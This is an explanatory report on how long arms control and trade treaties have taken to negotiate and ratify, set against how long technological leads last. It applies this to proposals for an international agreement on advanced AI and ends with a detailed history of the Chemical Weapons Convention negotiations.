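# How Long Arms Control and Technology Treaties Took to Negotiate, Compared with How Long Technological Leads Last

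## The time an agreement takes and the time a technological lead lasts

Arms control is cooperation between potential enemies to limit their weapons or military activities, with the aim of making war less likely or less destructive. Governments have concluded arms control agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and have used similar methods to reduce pollution and share new technologies. Such agreements usually take a long time to negotiate. For *Evolution of Treaties*, a report for the space policy organization Secure World Foundation, Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 negotiators and other specialists and examined ten treaties in detail. Most of the treaties took years of preparation, and often decades.

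A technological lead is how long one state or company has a capability before its nearest rival matches it. Leads end when rivals copy, steal or independently develop the technology. Some proposals for managing advanced AI would have the United States use its lead over China to obtain an international agreement on who may build the most powerful AI systems, how fast, and under what checks. The United States would have to conclude the agreement before China caught up.

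### Trading a lead for a settlement

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes using a technological lead to negotiate an agreement. He thinks superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the smartest human scientists, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. He wants the United States and its democratic allies to build a lead of perhaps two years, and to make China and other adversaries an offer once it is clear that the United States will win. The American side would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of the technology. In return, they would accept safety rules and a nonproliferation regime limiting who may build superintelligence. He cites as precedent the United States' offer of help with civilian nuclear technology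 to states that agreed not to build nuclear weapons, a bargain central to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, combined a threat and a reward in a similar way in a 2024 essay. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes his description of a coalition of democracies that holds "robust military superiority (the stick)" and offers the benefits of powerful AI to a growing group of countries that support its strategy. It is unclear how large a lead this requires. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* compares Amodei's phrase with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's older term "decisive strategic advantage", which means enough superiority to dominate the world completely. A rival facing that much superiority would have little say over the terms, while a rival whose software is only a generation behind would have much more.

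Whether a rival accepts the offer depends on how it compares signing with continuing to race. If China were two years behind, and Aschenbrenner is right about what two years are worth, refusing would leave it facing a superintelligent adversary with nothing comparable of its own. A guarantee of noninterference would then be valuable, and the benefits on offer would be things China could not yet produce. If China were only two months behind, both would be worth less, because it could expect to have its own system soon. The United States would also have less room to make concessions. Aschenbrenner expects a country with a two-month lead to race at full speed, since it could lose first place by pausing at all, whereas a country with a two-year lead could "cash in" part of it, for instance by delaying six months for extra safety work.

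The offer can also come too early. In Aschenbrenner's account, adversaries negotiate because they know they cannot win, but a state that still expects to catch up has no such reason. Nuclear diplomacy offers a small example. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) records that China declined the first Trump administration's invitation to join arms control talks, saying that it deployed far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States or Russia.

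Other proposals give up the lead to get an agreement. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, which Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes as an arms control deal. The United States and China would regulate frontier AI jointly, so that neither had to worry about the other cutting corners and racing ahead. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Axios, for its *First look* (2026), that development should take many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also lists the loss of the American technological lead as a drawback of its own proposal, and accepts that loss. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that any version of such a deal would satisfy both governments.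 Plan A gives China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which he expects Washington to refuse, while a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment.

A more basic objection is that a settlement may need no lead at all. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, writing in Lawfare in 2025, argued that a truce makes more sense the closer a race for powerful military technology is, because cooperation lets both powers arrive at about the same time and keeps the existing balance between them. Aschenbrenner thinks the opposite. In the 1980s, each superpower would still have had thousands of warheads after any agreed cut, so a secret crash programme could not have overturned the balance. If a few months' advantage in AI were decisive, a country that cheated could win outright, and each side would fear that the other was about to try. The disagreement depends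 on whether inspectors could detect a secret project before it produced a decisive result. If they could, the two powers could agree to Goldstein and Salib's truce even when neither was ahead, and the leader would need to settle before its lead ended only if it wanted terms in its favour.

### The stages of an agreement

An agreement begins with a proposal, which may come from a government, a campaign group or a scientist. The proposal makes no progress until a government adopts it. Bennett found that a very powerful state was involved at the start of every successful treaty on weapons of mass destruction, usually with a senior official pushing the idea from inside its government. Such a state can stall a proposal by doing nothing, and an approaching election is often enough to cause this. Most proposals have also stalled until a disaster or an imminent threat made them urgent.

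The next stage is pre-negotiation, which covers the proposals, studies and informal talks before formal negotiation opens. Officials and scientists work out definitions, test inspection methods and sound out other governments. Ministries can delay this stage because a national position is a compromise between departments, and reaching it can take as much bargaining as the treaty. In Washington, the defence department, the intelligence services, the Senate and the president have each rejected proposals. Allies slow the process when they hesitate to contradict one another, and the rival can decline to meet.

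Below, "negotiation time" means the time from the opening of official negotiations to signature, unless another starting or ending point is given. Formal talks move at the pace of the slowest participant. In a body that decides by consensus, such as the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, any member can block progress, and Bennett's interviewees said that members often do so to extract concessions on unrelated matters. A partisan or incompetent chair can also stop the work. Delegates rotate, and their successors sometimes do not know why their country contested a clause. Technology also changes in the meantime. Diplomats informally discussed several limits on space weapons in the 1970s, but by the 1980s the growing overlap of civil and military satellites had made the thinking behind them obsolete.

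Bennett also reports that shorter negotiations succeed more often, mainly because governments, staff and security conditions have less time to change. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The ten treaties were chosen from a list of 35 partly for their wide ratification and good compliance, so they provide little evidence about quick talks that failed. Short negotiations may also succeed more often because their agreements are easier to reach.

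Signature is the act by which a state accepts the text as negotiated, usually before the agreement binds it. Signing takes a day, but a head of government can put it off indefinitely. Ratification is the state's formal consent to be bound. Legislatures can delay an agreement at this stage. In the United States, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, which rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. Entry into force, the date from which the agreement legally binds its parties, depends on conditions in the text, such as how many states or which states must ratify. If the text requires a particular state to ratify, that state alone can keep the agreement from taking effect. According to the Congressional Research Service, the START I nuclear treaty of 1991 did not enter into force until late 1994, and the START II treaty of 1993 never did.

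The last stage is working verification, when the inspections, sensors, records and intelligence that parties use to check one another are in operation. Inspected states can refuse access, legislatures can withhold money, and an inspectorate needs time to recruit and train. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), point out that civilian and military uses of AI run on closely integrated and often identical systems, so monitoring one means looking into the secrets of the other. Companies and armed forces would therefore both have reasons to resist. Bennett finds that treaties without verification are easier to conclude, but the parties then have to rely on whatever their intelligence services can see.

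### When a lead ends

A lead in capability is different from a lead in the resources that produce it. In *2028 AI leadership* (2026), Anthropic wrote that democracies hold a substantial lead in compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. Whether more compute keeps a state ahead in capability for years depends on how well its rival uses the compute it has. Theft can also end a lead overnight. Aschenbrenner warned that China could steal the weights, the files that contain a trained model, and so skip the work of catching up.

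Analysts can date the end of a lead to the rival's first demonstration of the capability, to usable deployment, or to parity. Usable deployment comes after the demonstration, when the rival has enough of the capability, and it is reliable enough, to affect a war or an economy. Parity, when the two sides are roughly equal, may come later still. The American atomic monopoly ended with the first Soviet test in 1949, years before the Soviet Union could reliably strike the United States and longer still before the two arsenals were comparable. With AI, a rival's model might match the leader's on a test while the rival lacked the chips to run millions of copies.

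The date that matters for bargaining depends on what makes the leader's offer persuasive. If the leader is offering access to a technology that the rival cannot build, the rival's first demonstration of it already weakens the offer. If the offer rests on military superiority, the date when the rival deploys a usable version matters more.

The window is the part of a lead during which the leading state knows it is ahead and can still use the lead to bargain. It opens after the lead begins, because a government must first establish that it is ahead, by how much, and in something that matters. In a collection written with colleagues, Sarah Kreps expects a long, ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people), in which states are deeply uncertain about each other's capabilities. The rival must also recognise the lead, because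 an offer based on it will have little effect on a government that doubts it exists. Bennett uses "window" differently, for the moments when elections, crises and personalities happen to favour a treaty. The leading state needs both kinds of window to be open at the same time.

### The comparison as an inequality

Five durations, together with the length of the lead, determine whether a settlement fits. All are in months:

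**P + F + E + V < L − R**

P is the pre-negotiation time remaining once the leader recognises its lead. F is the length of the formal talks, up to signature. E is the time from signature to entry into force, including ratification. V is the further time until verification works. L is the length of the lead, and R is the time needed to recognise it. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic and are not estimates.

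| Invented case | P | F | E | V | Total | L − R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty started from nothing; parity after 36 months | 12 | 24 | 12 | 12 | 60 | 36 − 6 = 30 | 30 months too late |
| Terms prepared in advance, binding on signature; parity after 36 months | 3 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 18 | 36 − 6 = 30 | 12 months to spare |
| The same prepared terms; rival's first demonstration after 18 months | 3 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 18 | 18 − 6 = 12 | 6 months too late |

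The two lower rows use the same agreement but give opposite results because they count different events as the end of the lead. Preparation helps only to the extent that it is done before the lead begins. This is a reason to draft terms early, as Forethought, a research organisation, did in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Its draft treaty has nine founding members and gives the United States 52% of the votes. Outside countries that stop training frontier models are offered trade, restricted access to the systems, a share of the equity and a promise to respect their sovereignty. Forethought expects a smaller group to agree faster. But the coalition needs its own agreement before its offer to outsiders carries much weight, and negotiating that agreement uses up part of the same lead.

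Adding the stages together can overstate the time required, because stages overlap. For example, engineers can build monitoring equipment while diplomats are still arguing about the text. The test includes verification because, if the rival reaches parity before inspections work, the leader can neither tell whether the rival is complying nor fall back on being ahead. Some would say this is too strict, and that signature before the lead ends is enough. The agreement in the top row would fail that test too, since pre-negotiation and formal talks alone take 36 months and only 30 are available.

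*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a plan in which the United States and China would declare their computing infrastructure and the world would pause new training runs before the long negotiation over permanent rules began. If the pause held, the lead would stop shrinking during that negotiation, so only the pause would have to be agreed before the lead ran out. Agreeing a pause would take less time, but it would still require terms, consent and a way to check that data centres were running existing models and not training new ones. The summary concedes that a pause cannot stop every covert project and that the risk of a secret one grows the longer the pause lasts.

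Bargaining models and statistical studies help explain why negotiators delay and which features of a dispute go with longer talks, but they cannot predict how long a particular agreement will take. Treaty histories record how long negotiations took, though they mostly cover negotiations that produced a text. Records of past technological leads show how long leads lasted, and include the few cases in which the leader tried to negotiate while still ahead. Measurements of AI systems show when a rival first matched the leader's test score far more precisely than when it had a usable deployment. Forecasts are the only direct evidence on an AI agreement that nobody has yet negotiated, and their quality depends on the forecasters' judgement.

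## What bargaining models and statistical studies say about delay

Political scientists and economists often explain slow negotiations by what each side can gain from holding out. A state that refuses today's terms may get better ones later, but it goes without an agreement in the meantime. The political scientist James Fearon (1998) modeled this trade-off in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. He argued that states find it harder to settle on one of many possible deals when they expect to deal with each other for a long time. A common view held that this expectation makes cooperation easier, because each state can deter cheating by threatening to stop cooperating. Fearon agreed that it helps with enforcement, but states have to settle on a deal before they can enforce it.

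### Holding out for the better deal

In the model, two states choose between two deals. Each prefers a different deal but would rather have either than none. Fearon's example is a trade agreement that might or might not include a concession on a particular product. A deal z gives state 1 a benefit of z a year and state 2 a benefit of 1 − z, so state 1 prefers the deal with the higher z, called x, and state 2 prefers the one with the lower z, called y.

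Each state holds out for its preferred deal until one of them gives in, a contest that game theorists call a war of attrition. Until then, the two states lose c₁ and c₂ a year from having no agreement. Fearon treats the state that loses less as the more powerful on the issue. Both states discount the future at a rate r. When r is low, they value a benefit ten years away almost as much as one today.

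Once one state gives in, the agreement begins, and either state can gain by cheating. A cheater collects a larger yearly benefit, a, until the other state notices, which takes a detection lag Δ. After that, both stop cooperating for good. A state has no reason to cheat as long as

**rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − s)]**

where s is its own yearly share of the benefits and c is its own cost of having no agreement. The agreement holds only if this is true of both states. Fast detection helps, and so does a low discount rate, because a patient state cares more about the cooperation it would lose. Lopsided terms hurt, because the state with the smaller share has less to lose by cheating. Take some invented numbers: undetected cheating brings in ten times the agreement's total yearly benefit, having no agreement costs each state an amount equal to that benefit, and r is 10%. An equal split then survives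 a detection lag of up to about 18 months, and a 70–30 split survives only about 15. A leader that wants terms in its favour would therefore need somewhat faster verification than one content with an equal split.

To see where the delay comes from, take Fearon's own illustration. The better deal is worth 1 a year more to a state than the worse one, having no agreement costs each state 5 a year, and r is 10%. Winning the contest is worth 1 a year indefinitely, which has a present value of 1/0.10 = 10. Holding out costs 5 a year. A state will keep holding out only if its opponent is likely enough to give in, and the break-even rate here is 5/10, or 0.5 a year. The opponent's calculation is identical. Between them they give in at a combined rate of 1 a year, so the average delay is one year, and the chance of agreement within that year is about 63%. The general expression is

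**expected delay = (x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])**

If r falls to 5%, winning is worth 20. Each state will then hold out even when its opponent is half as likely to give in, and the average delay doubles to two years. Halving r also doubles the detection lag that an agreement can survive, so greater patience makes an agreement easier to enforce but slower to reach.

The delay also depends on how much is at stake and how much states lose without an agreement. If each state lost 2 a year in the illustration, the average delay would be two and a half years. States settle sooner if the gains from cooperating will be short-lived, because a better deal is worth little if it will soon lapse. Fearon contrasts central banks that agree to intervene together to stabilise a currency with Russia and Japan, whose dispute over the Kuril Islands has blocked investment, trade and aid. A border settlement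 is supposed to last indefinitely, so each side has much to gain from getting its terms.

The 63% figure comes from the slowest of the model's many equilibria, or stable combinations of strategies. In faster ones, a state may give in at the very start. Fearon also worked out a version in which neither state knows how much the other loses without an agreement. In that version, a state that can easily do without an agreement holds out longer, and its willingness to do so convinces the other side. As in the first version, a lower discount rate lengthens the delay.

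The most important assumption is that only two deals exist. Real negotiators can usually compromise between them. In models that allow this, and in which each side knows the other's position, negotiators generally agree at once whatever the discount rate. When each side is unsure of the other's position, theorists have found some equilibria in which agreement becomes immediate as waiting does less harm, and others in which the wait grows without limit. Fearon says bargaining theory gives no clear answer here. He adds that talks also drag on because the subject is complex, because scientists disagree, or because a government needs time to assemble support at home. Data are therefore needed to tell whether long-lived agreements really take longer to negotiate.

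### Agreements with an end date

Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) studied a random sample of international agreements from different issue areas in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* Agreements without a finite-duration provision, a clause that limits how long the agreement lasts, took twice as long to negotiate as agreements with one and other short-term agreements.

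This is what Fearon's argument implies, but the comparison does not show that adding an end date would halve the length of any given negotiation. The agreements were sampled at random, which makes them more representative than a list of famous treaties, but negotiators chose which ones would have end dates. They may put end dates on agreements about routine matters, which would have been settled quickly anyway. Negotiators in a hurry may also add an end date and concede more readily on everything else, in which case haste would explain the short talks. And an average across issue areas may not hold for security agreements between rivals, where suspicion slows talks however long the agreement is meant to last.

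Bearce and colleagues recommend the clause to negotiators who want a shorter bargaining phase and can accept a less durable agreement. A state with a shrinking lead may have lost it by the time the agreement runs out, and would then have to negotiate the next one as an equal or from a weaker position. A five-year agreement signed quickly might still suit that state better than a permanent one that nobody signs, but to get an agreement sooner, it would give up the terms it hoped its lead would secure.

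### Why the leader hurries and the rival waits

In Fearon's model, what each side loses by having no agreement stays constant throughout the talks. Those losses change when one side's technological lead is shrinking. As the rival catches up, it loses less by having no agreement and can expect better terms, while the leader can expect worse ones. The leader therefore wants to sign early, and the rival has a reason to delay.

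The strength of that reason depends on how much the rival loses by waiting. Suppose the leader offers it 30% of the gains from an agreement now, and the rival expects to get 50% in 12 months, once it has caught up. Let d be the fraction of the agreement's value that the rival loses each month it waits. Waiting is then worth 50 × (1 − d)¹² to the rival, so accepting is better only if this is less than 30, which requires d to be more than about 4.2% a month. If the leader offers 40% instead, d needs to be more than only about 1.8%. The table gives the same calculation for shorter and longer leads.

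| Offer to the rival now | Rival expects 50% in 6 months | In 12 months | In 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.2% a month | 4.2% a month | 2.1% a month |
| 40% | 3.7% a month | 1.8% a month | 0.9% a month |

Ordinary impatience would not get the rival to accept 30%, because a discount rate of 10% a year, as in Fearon's illustration, comes to less than 1% a month. The rival would need another reason to settle, such as benefits it badly wants now or fear of what the leader might do in the meantime. The table also shows why the rival has less reason to accept the offer as the lead shortens, since it has less time to wait for the same improvement.

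The leader can respond by offering more. If each month of delay reduces a deal's value to the rival by 1%, the rival should accept anything above about 44% now, because that is what 50% a year later is worth to it. The leader would keep almost 56%, compared with the 50% it would get by waiting until parity, so a full year's lead is worth about six percentage points in this example. The two sides could sign that deal on the first day if each knew the other's position. But the leader does not know whether the rival's monthly loss is 1% or 4%, and it may start by offering 30% to find out. A rival that is eager to settle can refuse in order to look patient. Fearon's second version describes this kind of delay.

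The example assumes that the rival will catch up on schedule. If the rival thought it had a 60% chance of doing so, and that the offer would otherwise still be 30% in a year, the break-even cost of waiting would fall from 4.2% to about 2.8% a month. The example also ignores the danger that the leader wins outright. In this arithmetic, a 4.2% chance each month that the rival ends up with nothing has the same effect as a 4.2% monthly cost of waiting, so a rival that believed Aschenbrenner's account of superintelligence might accept 30% at once. Finally, the example treats the size of the gains as fixed, but an early agreement might prevent losses to both sides.

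The example also assumes that signed terms last. Fearon notes that bargaining can start again when relative power shifts. A rival that expects to reopen the agreement at parity has little reason to refuse 30% today, but the leader then keeps its good terms for only a year. A rival that instead fears the leader will use its gains to extort more later may reject even a generous offer.

A leading state hurries to negotiate only if it thinks its lead is shrinking. Fearon quotes a June 1955 memo by the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, who believed that the Soviet economy could not indefinitely match American military output. Dulles concluded that this advantage gave the United States its greatest bargaining power, "a power which should not be cheaply relinquished". He preferred to continue an expensive arms race because he expected the Soviet Union to give up first. An American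 official who thought that export controls on advanced chips would widen the lead in AI would have the same reason to wait, but if the official were wrong, the United States would lose some of its lead before he found out.

### Deadlines and unanimity

The end of a lead resembles a deadline, and deadlines tend to bring concessions. Lechner and Wüthrich (2016), in *Seal the Deal?*, cite laboratory bargaining experiments in which formal deadlines made participants converge faster. They suggest that elections have a similar effect on democratic leaders, who want to show voters an agreement before they risk losing office.

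Outside the laboratory, deadlines have had mixed results. Fearon found that deadlines announced by the negotiators themselves were largely useless in the trade rounds held under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization. The Kennedy Round of the 1960s ended because the American president's authority to negotiate, which Congress had granted for a limited period, was about to expire. According to John Evans, whom Fearon quotes, other governments had hoped that the United States would concede more at the last moment rather than let the talks fail, but they gave up that hope when the administration did not ask Congress for an extension. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, a similar American deadline passed three times while the United States and the European Community each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies.

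Every government stood to lose an agreement if the Kennedy Round missed its deadline, whereas the end of a technological lead hurts mainly the leader, because the rival can then expect better terms. The leader could set its own deadline by promising to withdraw its offer on a certain date, but the rival would have reason to doubt that promise, since a leader that had lost its lead would want an agreement more than before.

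Voting rules matter when more than two states negotiate. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) models a group dividing a fixed gain over repeated rounds. At the start of each round, every player may declare that it will reject any share below some threshold. Each declaration binds with a given probability and otherwise fails, much as a government might use new evidence as an excuse to drop a public position. A randomly chosen player then proposes a division, and the others vote on it.

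In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, delay is always a possible outcome under unanimity. Outcomes without delay exist only if the group is small enough and declarations bind reliably enough, and delay gets worse as the group grows. Under any weaker rule, even one requiring the consent of all but one player, the model has no delay, because players must compete for a place in the winning coalition and a demanding player risks exclusion. Fearon makes a related point about the Single European Act negotiations, in which France and Germany raised the possibility of their own free trade area whenever talks with Britain stalled.

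The sharp difference between requiring "all" and "all but one" to agree comes from a simple model where everyone knows everyone else's interests and immediate agreement is best. Other theorists have found that when the gains from agreement change over time, a majority may agree when it would have done better to wait, and experiments support this finding. In practice, no voting rule can bind a great power against its will. The United States and China could adopt majority voting for the other members of an AI agreement, but each would keep a veto over its own participation. The voting rule their allies use could still affect talks between the two countries. Miettinen and Vanberg cite work showing that an alliance that chooses its negotiator by unanimity will send a more aggressive one than an alliance that chooses by majority.

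### How long talks have taken, and what lengthens them

Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, collected data on the negotiation of 168 multilateral agreements, which a later forecast for an AI agreement reused. She tested whether talks take longer when international or nongovernmental organisations take part, when more states take part, and when the agreement is to last longer. Her main finding was that when an intergovernmental organisation such as the United Nations made the first proposal, talks were longer on security and shorter on other subjects. Gilligan and Simonelli (2006), in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, introduced a similar set of 170 agreements, recording how long each negotiation took, who proposed first and how many states negotiated.

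The security result has at least two possible explanations. Governments may resist security proposals that none of them wrote, or international bodies may tend to take up the security problems that states have found hardest. If the second is right, the same talks would have been slow whoever started them. Either way, the finding gives little reason to expect that handing AI to an international organisation would speed up negotiations. But the finding comes from multilateral talks, and talks between two powers could go differently.

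Trade agreements provide the clearest averages because governments conclude many of them. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (2012), studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009, using news reports to date the announcements of negotiations and of deals. The average time between the two was 28 months, though it varied widely. Signature often came weeks or months after the deal. *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* counts up to enforcement instead, and gives a range from just under one year to over ten.

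Moser and Rose then used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how each factor changes the chance that talks still in progress will conclude at any given moment. They estimated that doubling the number of parties cuts that chance by roughly a third, and that it is about half as high for talks between countries from different regions as for talks within one region. Richer countries and countries more open to trade finished sooner, though the evidence for these two effects is weaker. Existing trade between the partners, the size of their populations and the gap between their incomes had no measurable effect. Participation by the United States or the European Union had no clear effect either.

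Moser and Rose compare their results on regional agreements with the history of the GATT rounds. In 1947, 23 participants cut 45,000 tariffs in six months, and by the Uruguay Round 123 participants needed 91 months. Rounds with more participants did not always take longer. The Torquay round of 1950–51 had 38 participants and took seven months, while the 1955–56 round in Geneva had 26 and took 16. The agenda also grew along with the membership, and eight completed rounds are too few to separate the effects of the two, which is why Moser and Rose turned to regional agreements. The length of a round also depends on which start and end dates are used. Their paper gives 22 months for the Dillon Round of the early 1960s, but a table reproduced in their summary on VoxEU, an economics website, gives 10.

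A bargain between Washington and Beijing would be helped by having few parties and hindered by the distance between regions. Neither estimate transfers directly to AI. The 28-month figure comes from trade negotiations, where a government that concedes too much loses some market share and can usually repair the damage later, whereas a government that misjudges an arms agreement may be unable to.

Trade talks vary greatly in length. India and Sri Lanka negotiated for 26 days before signing a preferential trade agreement in 1998, while South Korea and Australia negotiated for more than 14 years before signing theirs in 2014. Members of such an agreement give each other better terms than they give outsiders. Lechner and Wüthrich studied 198 preferential trade negotiations since 1990 to find out why some took so much longer than others. They treated the clauses each country had accepted in earlier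 agreements as the template it brought to the next negotiation. They then measured how far apart the partners' templates were, and how far the new agreement went beyond what each partner had accepted before.

The study used a two-stage model to estimate first which countries open talks with each other and then how long the talks last. Countries with similar templates were more likely to open talks. In the 2016 draft, the distance between templates had no effect on the length of talks, but in the revised models it lengthened them, so this result depends on how the analysis is set up. The effect of ambition held in both versions. In the draft, democracies reached agreement faster than other governments until a new agreement went beyond about 19% of their established commitments, at which point their leaders became reluctant. Investment, services and intellectual property were the hardest subjects.

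The proposed explanation is that voters cannot tell how unfamiliar commitments will affect them, so elected leaders insist on exceptions, which take time to negotiate. During the talks on the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among 12 countries, Australia and New Zealand resisted American demands for long exclusive rights over drug test data because they wanted to protect their public health systems. An AI agreement would consist almost entirely of commitments that no government has accepted before, which suggests that it would be slow to negotiate. However, the study's revised results tied the delay to groups of democracies, and China is not a democracy. China might be able to accept unfamiliar terms quickly while the United States could not, and the talks would then move at the American pace.

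Events unrelated to the subject of a negotiation can also stop it, and these models do not include them. In 2010, China postponed trade talks with Norway after the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Peace Prize.

### Ratifying disarmament treaties

*Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* (Onderco and Vignoli, 2025) uses data from 1976 to 2020 to estimate how long states take to ratify these treaties once the text exists. It examines how this time depends on the treaty and on each state's security. It describes each treaty by its obligation (how strictly it binds its members), precision (how exactly it spells out what they must do), and delegation (how much authority it gives to outside bodies to interpret or monitor the rules).

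States were slower to join more binding treaties and faster to join precise ones. They were also faster to join treaties that delegated authority, which is surprising because governments often object to outside inspectors. A government may be more willing to ratify when it can see exactly what the treaty requires and expects someone to check the other members. The precise treaties with inspectorates may also have covered weapons that most states did not want anyway. States in rivalries ratified more slowly, and Onderco and Vignoli found only weak evidence that having allies speeds ratification.

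The finding about rivalry matters most for an AI settlement, because the two states whose consent is essential would be each other's main rivals. The estimates describe treaties open to many states, including a large number with little at stake. They can indicate the direction of an effect, but not how many months ratification would take in the Senate or in Beijing. They do suggest that weakening the inspection rules might not speed up ratification.

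### The negotiations missing from the data

The studies of negotiation time use samples of completed agreements, which leave out talks that collapsed or never ended. Moser and Rose took their sample from a World Trade Organization database of signed agreements. The Doha Round, which had run for more than 123 months without a result when they wrote, appears only in their historical comparison.

Suppose governments open ten negotiations. Six produce signed agreements after an average of 24 months, and four are still going after ten years. A researcher who studies only signed agreements will report an average of 24 months, and would report the same average if the other four had collapsed within half a year. A leader that expects its lead to last another 30 months might find that figure reassuring, although its chance of finishing in time was at most six in ten. The average measures only how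 long successful talks took, but the leader needs to know the chance that talks opened today will produce an agreement by a given date.

Leaving out failed negotiations can also distort estimates of what lengthens talks. If negotiations over permanent agreements fail more often than those over temporary ones, the permanent agreements that Bearce and colleagues sampled were the easier ones to negotiate, and permanent agreements may actually take more than twice as long to negotiate as temporary ones. The bias could go the other way for a factor that makes hopeless talks break up early.

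Researchers can include unfinished negotiations if they can find them. Models such as the one Moser and Rose used can count each one as having lasted at least as long as it has so far. But compiling the list is difficult. Official databases record signed agreements, while governments often let failed talks lapse without announcing it, and a researcher then has to decide when, or whether, they ended. Studies of ratification have somewhat less of this problem, because anyone can see which states have not yet ratified a treaty, but they also leave out every negotiation that never produced a treaty text.

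Some negotiations are missing from these studies because they never began. Fearon argued that states do not bargain seriously over an agreement they expect to be unenforceable. Instead, he said, they talk about how monitoring might work, sign something vague, or do nothing. In the 1950s, when the Soviet Union rejected inspections on its territory, American officials used arms control talks largely for propaganda. Serious bargaining began in the early 1960s over nuclear tests that each side could detect from outside the other's borders. If AI is now at the earlier stage, with no accepted way to check what a rival is training, the delays these studies measure would not include the years spent finding one.

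## Why published durations for the same treaty differ

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and requires its members to destroy any they have. Published accounts give very different figures for how long it took to negotiate. Bennett puts it at about 8 years. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, says 12, and ADST, an American association that records diplomats' recollections, says nearly 20. Dorn (1994), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, counted almost a quarter of a century. Reaching Critical Will's *Chemical weapons* gives 24 years in one sentence and a decade in the next. All of these figures are defensible, because they use different events as the start and end of the negotiation.

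### From the Geneva agenda to a working draft

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons in war but left states free to make and store them. In 1968 Sweden got chemical and biological weapons onto the agenda of the disarmament committee in Geneva. The United States and the Soviet Union chaired the committee jointly, so the new item meant both had agreed to discuss the subject. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) dates the chemical weapons item to 15 August 1968.

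Negotiators soon separated biological from chemical weapons, and in April 1972 governments signed a treaty on biological weapons that committed its members to keep negotiating about chemical ones. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990) explains why the chemical treaty was harder to negotiate. Armies had used chemical weapons repeatedly and valued them more than biological weapons, whose battlefield effects seemed unpredictable. The United States and Britain in particular would not accept a chemical ban as simple as the biological one.

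Several states submitted drafts in the 1970s. Washington and Moscow agreed at a 1974 summit to prepare a joint proposal, and they held bilateral talks from 1976 to 1980 that produced no treaty. According to *Genesis and Historical Development*, a history from NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, a joint working group discussed controls on the ingredients of chemical weapons, a permanent secretariat, routine inspections, and "challenge" inspections, which a member can demand at a site it finds suspicious. These ideas were later included in the convention. Bernauer writes that delegations in Geneva discussed chemical weapons only in plenary meetings and informal consultations until 1979.

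The Geneva committee set up a working group on chemical weapons on 17 March 1980. NACWC's wording could suggest 1978, but FAS and Bernauer both give 1980. At first the group could only define the issues for negotiation. On 18 April 1984 the American vice president, George Bush, presented a draft treaty with mandatory inspections. The Soviet Union dismissed it at once. But the UN secretary-general had announced that Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran, and the conference now told the group to start drafting a ban. The American draft became the basis of the delegations' "rolling text", which recorded what they had agreed and what they still disputed.

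### What ended the stalemate

Inspection was the main obstacle, and the American offer to accept on-site inspections was partly a bluff. Bennett's interviewees said that the United States did not want them either, and made the offer because it expected a Soviet refusal that it could criticise. When the Soviet Union accepted, the American delegation had to reverse its position, which slowed the drafting.

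Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms changed Soviet policy, and on 6 August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister told the conference that his government would accept challenge inspections with no right of refusal. That October, delegates visited a Soviet chemical weapons installation. Photographs of a chemical attack on civilians in northern Iraq in March 1988 increased the pressure for a ban. From late that year, governments ran trial inspections at factories and military sites.

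The United States also made concessions. In September 1989 President Bush dropped the demand for total verifiability and said he would accept enough verification to proceed with confidence. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1990 to stop producing chemical weapons and cut their stocks, though the agreement never entered into force. NACWC dates the last big American concession to 1992, when Washington gave up its demand to keep some weapons for retaliation.

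As the superpowers settled their differences, other governments' objections became more important. Several Arab states linked chemical disarmament to progress on nuclear disarmament. Developing countries wanted freer trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes, and a group of supplier countries promised to review its export controls. According to NACWC, this promise was probably the key to broad support.

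Bush also obtained agreement on a one-year deadline. Australia presented a compromise draft in March 1992, and the German chairman of the negotiating committee issued a complete text on 22 June. The conference adopted the final version 73 days later, on 3 September. The deadline was met, unlike most of those in the GATT trade rounds, but negotiators had already settled the dispute that had held up the talks longest.

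Governments began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention in Paris on 13 January 1993, according to SIPRI's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) and UNODA, but FAS lists 130 signatures under 12 January and the American one under the 13th. The convention was to enter into force 180 days after the 65th ratification, which was Hungary's. It entered into force on 29 April 1997, and counting back 180 days gives 31 October 1996 for Hungary's ratification. Bennett's table gives 1 April 1997 for entry into force, but his bibliography has the correct date.

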